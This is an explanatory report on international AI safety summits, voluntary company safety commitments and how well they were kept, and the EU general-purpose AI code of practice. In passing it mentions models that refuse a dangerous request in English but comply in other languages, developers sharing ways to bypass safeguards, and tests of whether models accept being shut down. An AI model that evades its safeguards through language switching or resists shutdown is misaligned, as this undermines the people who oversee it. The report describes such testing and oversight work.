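India named the fourth summit the AI Impact Summit and used it to promote AI for economic and social development. It ran from 16 to 20 February 2026. TIME reported that hundreds of thousands of people came to the city, a scale closer to a trade fair than to the meeting Clifford had planned at Bletchley.

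Pichai, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, posed for a group photograph with Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to The Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also attended. The American and Chinese heads of state did not, NBC News reported in *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*.

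Both countries nevertheless endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Eighty-six countries and two international organisations supported it when India published it, and three more countries joined later. The signatories called for secure and trustworthy AI but made no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The lack of commitments probably helps explain why the United States endorsed it a year after refusing to sign in Paris. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that the Trump administration may support voluntary cooperation but still oppose formal global bodies to govern AI.

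The companies again had their own text, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced on 19 February. In it, companies voluntarily promise to help measure how people and businesses use AI, to give policymakers better evidence, and to improve how they evaluate their models across languages and cultures. The second promise can reveal safety problems, but neither requires a company to hold back a dangerous model, so Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) somewhat overstates them by calling them "a pair of safety commitments".

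The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the participants, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. xAI and Mistral are not listed, but The Asia Group gives these names only as examples, so either company may have taken part.

Companies are due to provide the usage data by the next AI summit. The Seoul text set a similar deadline, requiring companies to publish limits on their own models by the summit in France.

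### The network of government institutes

The summits also led to public bodies that test AI models. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley, and the United States announced an institute of its own. The British institute's first task was to prepare to evaluate the models due in 2024. Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced institutes by the time of the Seoul summit, where leaders signed a statement of intent meant to stop the institutes from each inventing separate methods. Under the statement, the institutes would share information about models, monitor accidents, and exchange tests or build them together.

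The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) lists the founding members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the earlier statement in Seoul but were not founding members, while Kenya was a founding member that had not signed it. China was not a member, although it announced a roughly comparable body of its own around the time of the Paris summit.

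In one of the network's joint exercises, Singapore, Japan and Britain led a test of how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea contributed. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) says the members wanted a better shared method for testing models across many languages. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language, which an English-only test would miss.

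In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says that the new focus reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*. It is hard to tell how much the change affected the work, since the institutes had been developing tests from the start. The members have since met in Seoul, and in July 2026 they published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which gives guidance on tests that software runs and scores. It includes advice on defining an evaluation's purpose and selecting suitable tests.

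The network could ease one of the developers' worries about each other, because if several governments test in the same way, a company can expect its rivals to face the same tests. It also would not need to prepare for different tests in every country. But shared methods do not give the institutes access to unreleased models, and the early trouble over the Bletchley promise suggests that access is the harder problem.

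### Did wider agendas weaken the promises?

Critics of the series argue that each host added subjects to attract more guests, and that safety got less attention as a result. After Seoul, CSIS thought this criticism had some merit, because the focus on safety had set Bletchley apart from many other diplomatic meetings on AI. The criticism was much louder after Paris. The Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign the declaration, and Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a steady shift from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley to the real-world impact of AI in New Delhi.

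About 150 people attended the Bletchley summit, which had 29 signatories, counting the EU. The New Delhi summit drew far larger crowds and had 88 signatories. Over the same period, the companies went from supporting tests of their next models to supplying data on how customers use their models.

At Seoul, the companies made the strictest promise of the summit series, even though the hosts had already widened the agenda beyond safety. Britain was co-hosting and wanted to build on the Bletchley summit. The companies also had a separate text, so they did not have to find wording on innovation and inclusivity that dozens of governments could accept. A summit with a broad agenda can evidently still produce a serious safety agreement if a host is determined to get one.

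A new American administration had also taken office three weeks before the Paris summit, and its vice president came to argue against heavy regulation. More than half of the original Seoul signatories were American companies, which now had much less reason to expect pressure from their own government. The signatories had also already made their promise. The next step would have been for governments and companies to agree on common thresholds, as the ministers in Seoul had planned, and that is far harder than asking each company to write its own. Four summits are too few to separate these causes, but the change of administration probably mattered at least as much as the longer agenda.

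The hosts deny that they were sacrificing safety for other goals. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea argued that widening the discussion would help unite separate efforts and promote AI standards worldwide. In the Seoul Declaration, leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". Vaishnaw defended the New Delhi commitments on similar grounds, saying that making AI work well across languages and cultures was especially important for poorer countries.

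This argument has some merit. The institutes' multilingual tests show that inclusion can matter for safety in practice, and a country with no say in the discussion has little reason to adopt its conclusions. But this is a reason to add subjects, and it does not explain why the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul to work on were no longer prominent in Paris.

The wider agendas also did little to bring competing developers together, because all seven had already attended Bletchley and Seoul, when the summits were mainly about risk and the guest lists were short. The larger summits added countries, investors and smaller companies.

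## Did the companies that signed keep their promises?

Sixteen companies made the White House promises of 2023 and twenty made the Seoul promises of 2024, including those that joined late. Neither text named an inspector, so academics and non-profits have checked whether the companies complied, mostly using what the companies publish about themselves. By mid-2026, most of the leading developers had published the documents they promised, though these were often incomplete. Four of them had also loosened their promise to stop building a model they could not make safe, the commitment that could cost them the most.

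### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on the eight White House promises. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the exact wording. The promise to attack models before release, for example, became three indicators: whether the company's own staff did it, whether outsiders did it, and whether the tests covered every danger on the list. A company earned a point only if it had published evidence itself by 31 December 2024. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

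The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on protecting the weights of unreleased models, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of them, including Meta, scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 23%, from a table in which Palantir has full marks instead of none.) A zero does not prove that a company guards its weights badly, because describing the defences in detail could help a thief and the White House had not asked companies to publish them. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

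The companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. But half of them received full scores because they made no models that produce sound or images. The other half averaged 84%.

Some of the promises were so vague that the researchers had to decide what counted as keeping them. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. They were stricter about sharing information with government, where only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point, for agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

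### Who published a safety framework

The main Seoul promise is easier to check because it was for a specific document, a safety framework, by the Paris summit of February 2025. Three of the original 16 signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) already had one when they signed, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models.

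MLex (2025) reported that the four late signatories were Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. METR (2025) listed twelve frameworks as of March 2025. Nine were new, from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI, whose framework was still a draft.

Some companies published something but still fell short of the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the original 16 companies just after the deadline and found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fulfilled every part of it. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

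Six signatories had published nothing when METR compiled *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, are borderline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight defaulters, evidently including both.

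Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral may have an unpublished one, since it has signed the European code of practice, which requires companies to give a framework to the European Commission's AI Office. That would help European regulators, but it would not fulfil the Seoul promise to publish.

### One promise, followed at xAI

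xAI's record shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has kept even a clear promise. In AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, companies promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks", including risk thresholds, by the summit in France.

A month after the summit opened, xAI had only a draft framework, which included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, it released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds in tests of hacking ability, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. xAI had promised to share its evaluation results, but it published no model card, the report on capabilities and safety tests that usually comes with a new model. In August, it published the final framework without the draft's thresholds.

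xAI published a framework six months late, and it is debatable whether that framework set thresholds. In a later survey, METR credited it with some because the final version contains numerical limits based on benchmark scores, but xAI describes these as measures it "may utilize". An optional limit falls well short of what xAI accepted in Seoul. In 2026, expert reviewers similarly found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

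### How much the frameworks commit companies to

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, has published the most detailed assessment of the twelve frameworks. Its researchers used 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and the Emirati company G42 with 24%, though SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft 18% and xAI 16%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

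The standard is harsh for such a young industry. However, a company that copied its competitors' best provision on each point would score 54%, three times the median, so the low scores can't all be because the problem is hard. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept.

A simpler test is whether the frameworks contain what the Seoul text required. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. xAI and Amazon set conditions for halting a release but not for halting development, though both had promised in Seoul to halt either if necessary.

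### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised at the White House to publish reports on major new models more powerful than the best then available. Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as ahead on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it was hard to argue that the promise did not apply.

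About three weeks after the release, Google published a six-page model card, which one governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome". In an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI in August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its international pledges. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. They warned that the release "sets a dangerous precedent", as quoted in TIME. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) repeats Google's response from an earlier exchange, that any suggestion it had reneged was "inaccurate".

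The public could use the model for three weeks before they could read anything about its safety tests. Google can reasonably argue that this did not break the literal terms of its promise, because it had called the model a "preview" and neither the White House text nor the Seoul text specifies how soon a report must follow a release. But the promise is of little use if a company can delay the report by calling a model a preview.

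The episode also shows how quickly a compliance score goes out of date. Wang and colleagues had given Google the point for reporting safety evaluations, but their evidence ended three months before the release.

### Weaker and stronger promises in 2026

The newest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators with no fixed weights, and the institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4.0 and a C as 2.0. The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development, but it left the grading to the panel. The index measures more than compliance, because it also covers matters that companies made no promises about at Seoul, such as limits on military use.

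| Developer | White House promises kept, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Seoul framework | Framework score, 2025 (*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*) | Overall safety score, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Before Seoul | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | Before Seoul | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google | 77% | Before Seoul | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | By March 2025 | 18% | Not graded |
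| Meta | 67% | By March 2025 | 21% | 1.32 |
| xAI | Did not sign | Draft by March 2025, final in August | 16% | 0.65 |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None by June 2026 | None to score | 0.33 |

The panel's most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. Anthropic had committed to pausing regardless of what its competitors did. Under version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, it would only consider a pause, and the decision would depend partly on its competitors' actions. OpenAI's revised framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to rivals, and the reviewers judged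 that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its pledge.

The Seoul promise lets companies revise their approach if they publish their reasons, so changing a framework does not in itself break it. Companies have made such changes often. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025 and another four between February and May 2026. But the Seoul text has no exemption for a company whose competitors do not stop, so a pledge to stop only if others do is weaker than what these companies signed.

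The reviewers wanted each company to honour the pledge whether or not its rivals did, and warned that conditional promises encourage a race to the bottom. The companies can fairly reply that pausing alone would let a less careful rival take the lead, but that is an argument for a joint promise, which they had not made. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, provided that well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. According to the Future of Life Institute, neither specified what would trigger such a pause or who would judge it.

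Other parts of the frameworks became stronger. Google DeepMind extended its framework to manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. Meta added provisions on loss of control and promised to publish a description of how its models should behave, including whether they should accept being shut down, along with tests of whether they do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had credited both Meta and xAI with meaningful steps towards a structured framework. Seven months later, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth in the index, but xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

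Some of these improvements may be due to the law. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that improves its framework in 2026 may be preparing for regulators more than keeping its 2024 promise.

### What published documents leave out

A score based on a company's documents can miss precautions that the company never described and give credit for ones it never took. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that they can't tell these cases apart. The Future of Life Institute has the same problem. It lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, but the evidence is Anthropic's own answer to a survey. It also could not assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

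Openness can even count against a company. OpenAI was the only one of the nine to disclose how the timing of its outside tests related to its own use of a model. It reported that testers finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, and the reviewers criticised it for the gap. The other eight, which did not disclose their timing, may do the same or worse.

An external audit, in which an independent body checks a company's controls, would settle some of these questions. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says Anthropic and G42 have promised such reviews. In 2025, Anthropic's promise covered only whether staff had followed the procedures. A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had run every required test without judging whether the model was safe to release.

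### Did signing change what companies did?

Wang and colleagues lean towards the view that companies signed what they were already doing. The seven companies that made the White House promises in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while the eight that joined that September scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the promises were a better fit for the first group's business practices. But they did not score what the companies were doing before they signed, so they can't show how much any of them changed. The Seoul text also fits this view, at least for the leading companies. Its drafters took inspiration from the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025).

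The other thirteen original signatories are a better test, because they had no detailed framework when they signed. Seven of them, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, had at least a draft within ten months. Some might have written one anyway because European rules were on the way, but so many doing so this quickly suggests that the deadline had an effect. Mistral still did not produce one. Signing also made no visible difference among Chinese developers. The three that signed published no framework, and neither did Alibaba or DeepSeek, which had not signed.

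There is much less evidence that signing affected which models the companies built or released. Companies restricted some powerful models in the first half of 2026, but they may have had commercial or legal reasons, and no study has traced such a decision to the Seoul promise. Anthropic had adopted its policy in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. In Seoul it agreed, alongside its rivals, to stop if necessary, but it loosened its pledge less than two years later.

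## Why did Meta refuse the European code of practice while its rivals signed?

All seven developers accepted the Seoul commitments in 2024, although no law required them to. In July 2025, the European Union published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which was backed by a law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed one of its three chapters, and Meta refused. The companies faced the same law and the same deadline, so neither can explain on its own why only Meta refused.

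The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. It requires any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models capable enough to count as a "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and keep the models secure. The Act describes these duties in general terms, and the code sets out practical ways to meet them.

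### How the EU drafted the code

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, convened the process. It opened a call for participants on 30 July 2024 and held the first plenary online two months later. The nearly 1,000 participants included companies that build on the developers' models, copyright holders and academics, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), from the European Parliament's research service, gives a Commission figure of nearly 1,400 for the first round. Member states followed the work through a board of national representatives, and public bodies from other parts of the world could observe.

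The AI Office divided the plenary into four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how a company should govern it internally. The Office chose 13 independent experts to chair the groups and write the text. Yoshua Bengio, who also led the scientific report for the government summits, chaired the group on technical measures, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

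The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. After each one, the working groups met online, participants sent written comments, usually within about two weeks, and the chairs rewrote the text. Few participants could speak at length. The organisers said in *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* that they would invite a "balanced set" of participants to make remarks, while everyone else could respond through interactive tools such as polls. By the third draft, the chairs had reduced the text to two commitments for all developers and 16 more for those with systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The chairs missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025 and delivered the final version on 10 July, about three weeks before the developers' duties took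 effect.

The AI Office also gave developers separate access to the chairs by inviting them to their own workshops in every drafting round. It scheduled the first for 23 October 2024, before there was a draft. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justifies the separate workshops on the grounds that the code is mainly for developers. The workshops ran under the Chatham House Rule, and the other participants received only high-level minutes.

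### Did the developers have too much influence?

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, published an investigation into how the code was drafted. According to Euronews (2025), they found that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports that civil society groups were often limited to emoji reactions on an online platform.

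The campaigners then prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, saying that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Later that June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the process neared its end.

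Dawn reported in July that EU officials denied industry pressure had weakened the code. The chairs had planned extra workshops for civil society in the last round, which suggests they saw some need to correct the balance between industry and civil society.

Nobody disputes that access was unequal, because the Commission itself announced the developers' workshops. How much difference the workshops made is harder to establish. WITNESS, a human rights group, objected that the third draft had backed away from requiring outside evaluation by default. Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, thought the developers had won important concessions. But developers complained too. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* cites a confidential paper in which Meta called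 the second draft "regulatory overreach". It also cites a complaint from Google that other participants outweighed the developers.

### What the code contains and what signing brings

The final code has 40 measures in three chapters. The transparency chapter applies to every developer of general-purpose models and includes a standard form for documenting them.

The copyright chapter also applies to every developer and has five measures. Signatories promise that the programs they use to collect text and images from the web will obey robots.txt, a file where a website's owner can list what such programs should leave alone. Copyright holders consider this inadequate because robots.txt was not designed for this purpose, but Marcelin and Apraxine note that copyright holders have not agreed on a replacement. The experts also recommended that developers exclude known piracy sites from their training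 data.

The safety and security chapter applies only to the few developers whose models pose systemic risks. They must have a framework for assessing and reducing those risks, evaluate their models, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. Much of this resembles what the companies had promised in Seoul, but a regulator can now ask whether they are doing it.

Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must obey the AI Act whether or not they sign. A signatory can show that it complies by following the code, and the Commission promises it less paperwork and more legal certainty in return. Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). A developer that doesn't sign has to find its own way to comply, but it can't ignore the code,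 because the Commission planned to use it as the benchmark, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025).

### Who signed, and the reasons they gave

Mistral was the first leading developer to agree to sign, and OpenAI followed on 11 July, the day after the code was published, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Mistral agreed even though it had recently joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the AI Act, which the Commission refused (The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*).

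OpenAI gave commercial reasons as well as safety ones. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI promised to sign if the member states' board approved the text, and used the occasion to launch a European expansion. It described EU countries as among its top markets for subscribers, developers and business customers. It also said the code reinforced its existing practices, such as publishing test results and maintaining its own safety framework.

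Anthropic similarly pointed out that the frameworks the code required built on its own policy. It wanted a common industry standard of openness about risk, but also rules that would stay flexible as testing methods improved. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said within days of Meta's refusal that his company would probably sign, and it did.

Google signed with more reservations. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, the company said the final text was better than earlier versions but could still slow down AI in Europe. It worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that might expose trade secrets. It still hoped the code would help Europeans get new AI tools promptly.

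xAI shared the concern about copyright but acted on it differently. It called the copyright provisions over-reach, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and signed only the safety and security chapter. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists xAI separately from the 26 companies that had signed in full by 4 August.

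Meta had announced its refusal on 18 July. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", in a statement quoted in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). He argued that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". According to TipRanks, he also cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Airbus and Siemens, had asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the law.

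### Which explanation fits Meta?

Kaplan's argument about legal uncertainty is difficult to reconcile with how the Act works. Meta has the same duties whether or not it signs, and by refusing it gives up a method of compliance that the Commission has already accepted. The code also states that it creates no new obligations, as the law firm Paul, Weiss noted. Meta could reasonably doubt that assurance, because 40 detailed measures may well go further than the general duties they interpret. If Meta thinks they do, not signing leaves it more room to argue about what the Act requires. But Google had some of the same worries and put them on record while signing.

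Copyright can explain only part of Meta's refusal. xAI rejected the copyright chapter but accepted the one on safety, and Meta could have done the same, then or later.

In 2025, when Meta was best known for its Llama series, its open-weight models seemed a better explanation for its refusal. A developer can't recall open-weight models, so it may find safety duties that continue after release harder to meet. But Mistral also releases open weights, and it signed the code. This comparison would be weaker if Mistral's 2025 models were not capable enough to count as systemic risks, because the safety chapter would not yet have applied to them.

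Meta's later behaviour is stronger evidence. It kept the first Muse Spark closed when it released the model in April 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*), but it still did not sign the code. Openness would not have freed its best models from the Act's main safety duties either. The Act excuses genuinely open models from some documentation, but not if they pose systemic risks.

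Political support in Washington probably made it easier for Meta to refuse. The American mission to the EU had written to the Commission opposing the code, and the US administration later accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft could have relied on the same support, and they signed. Meta did not always follow Washington's wishes, either. In June 2026, it was the only major American developer that had not agreed to let the US government review its models, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026).

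That episode suggests that Meta was more reluctant than its rivals to let any government examine its models. It had accepted the White House and Seoul promises, which largely left it to judge itself. In July 2026 it also signed a different European code, on labelling AI-generated content. PPC Land (2026) reports that Meta presented this as continuing the labelling work it began in February 2024. Meta signed less than three weeks after the Commission had provisionally found Instagram and Facebook in breach of another EU law, so bad relations with Brussels do not always stop it from signing.

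Much like the code Meta refused, the labelling code is voluntary, supports duties that apply anyway, and gives signatories an easier way to prove that they comply. Meta therefore has no general objection to such codes, and its complaint must have been about the earlier code's contents or the supervision that came with it. The contents of the safety chapter alone do not convincingly explain the refusal, because Meta had already published a safety framework, which SaferAI scored slightly above Google DeepMind's.

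Meta may also have had less to gain commercially. OpenAI was selling subscriptions and business services in Europe, where customers may prefer a supplier that follows an officially approved code. Meta earned most of its money from advertising and gave its Llama models away, so it probably cared less about attracting such customers. This is an inference from the companies' businesses, and Kaplan did not mention it. If it is correct, Meta now has more reason to sign than it did in 2025. Developers get access to its Muse Wonder model through Meta's own service, and the model will also power a paid AI agent, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026).

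### Signatories and enforcement in late 2026

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, and Meta was still not among them. Eight of the original 26 were no longer listed, and there were three new signatories, including the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs. None of the eight was a leading developer, and the Commission does not explain why they are missing. xAI had still signed only the safety chapter. The labelling code, which covers many more kinds of company, had more than 180 signatories by the end of July, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

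Meta also loses some influence by staying out. The signatories have set up a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help make sure that companies apply the code consistently. Meta had a say in the drafting, but as a non-signatory it is not part of the group that discusses how the code works in practice.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect. For models already on the market by August 2025, it has to wait until August 2027 (IDPC, *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it now expects developers either to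 have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in some other way. Meta therefore still has to do much of the work it would have done as a signatory.

Companies that signed the code still face questions from the Commission. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to go beyond information requests if necessary, by running its own evaluations, imposing fines and removing models from the market. They also wanted the EU to develop ways to check what developers report, because the strictest duties in the Act still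 rely on the companies' own declarations.

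## Do rivals join when another developer does the inviting?

Governments convened the summits and the drafting of the European code, but developers have also tried to organise their rivals. They have founded one body together, and in 2026 several praised each other's plans for a regulator. There is much less evidence that developers attend when a single competitor invites them. Anthropic announced such a meeting in June 2026, and no rival seems to have publicly agreed to attend.

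### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, five days after their White House promises. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The four founders had issued the invitation jointly, so joining did not mean accepting the leadership of any one competitor.

The Frontier Model Forum's founding announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, which it defined as models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this definition excludes every existing model. The Forum's present twelve-month test is much easier to meet. The founders also planned to support uses of AI such as early cancer detection, but the Forum has since narrowed its work to safety and security, mainly the risk that AI will help people carry out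 cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

In March 2025, the members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. Competitors can accept such an agreement fairly easily, because a developer that discovers a new way to bypass models' safeguards can warn the others without delaying a product, and it will want the same warning in return.

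There is no public record of xAI or Mistral applying to join the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's entry conditions may be enough to explain this, since neither company had published a final safety framework by June 2025. Membership is also weak evidence of how a company will act elsewhere, since Meta was a member when it refused to sign the European code.

### Anthropic's invitation

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published a post about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. The company wanted developers to be able to pause if their rivals verifiably stopped too. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out that developers had no way to check this, no agreed thresholds and nobody with the standing to call a pause. Dawn reported that Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, therefore planned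 to bring together policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and rival AI companies in the coming months.

Anthropic wrote that a pause by one company would not start the wider discussion that was missing. Earlier in the year, when it loosened its pledge to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Fortune (2026). If Kaplan was right, a meeting of rivals was the obvious next step, though a rival might reasonably be suspicious of an invitation from a company that had just loosened its pledge.

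Journalists asked OpenAI, xAI, Alphabet, Meta and Mistral whether they would join the call, and none responded immediately, according to News Times' *AI could soon improve without human intervention, Anthropic says* (2026). This is weak evidence of reluctance, because press offices often miss same-day deadlines and Anthropic had given no date beyond "the coming months". No later answer from the five seems to be public, nor does a guest list or an account of the meeting. The Institute may have held the meeting privately, as organisers of expert retreats usually do, or it may not have held it yet.

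A day before Anthropic's post, OpenAI published a policy paper, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which said that democratic governments must make the rules and that the pace of AI should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group". The paper came too early to be a reply, but it suggests that OpenAI would rather have a government as convener than a competitor. A few days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published their own warning about AI that does AI research. They expected AI systems to be doing perhaps a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*. OpenAI agreed with much of Anthropic's assessment but did not publicly accept its invitation.

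OpenAI held its own meeting in San Francisco on 17 June. In *What We Learned at the OpenAI Forum*, Pruet (2026) describes the guests as leaders from philanthropy, national security, universities and healthcare. Most were potential users of OpenAI's models, and the meeting was about how to make good use of frontier AI. A company can hold a meeting like this without its competitors' cooperation.

### Three plans for a regulator

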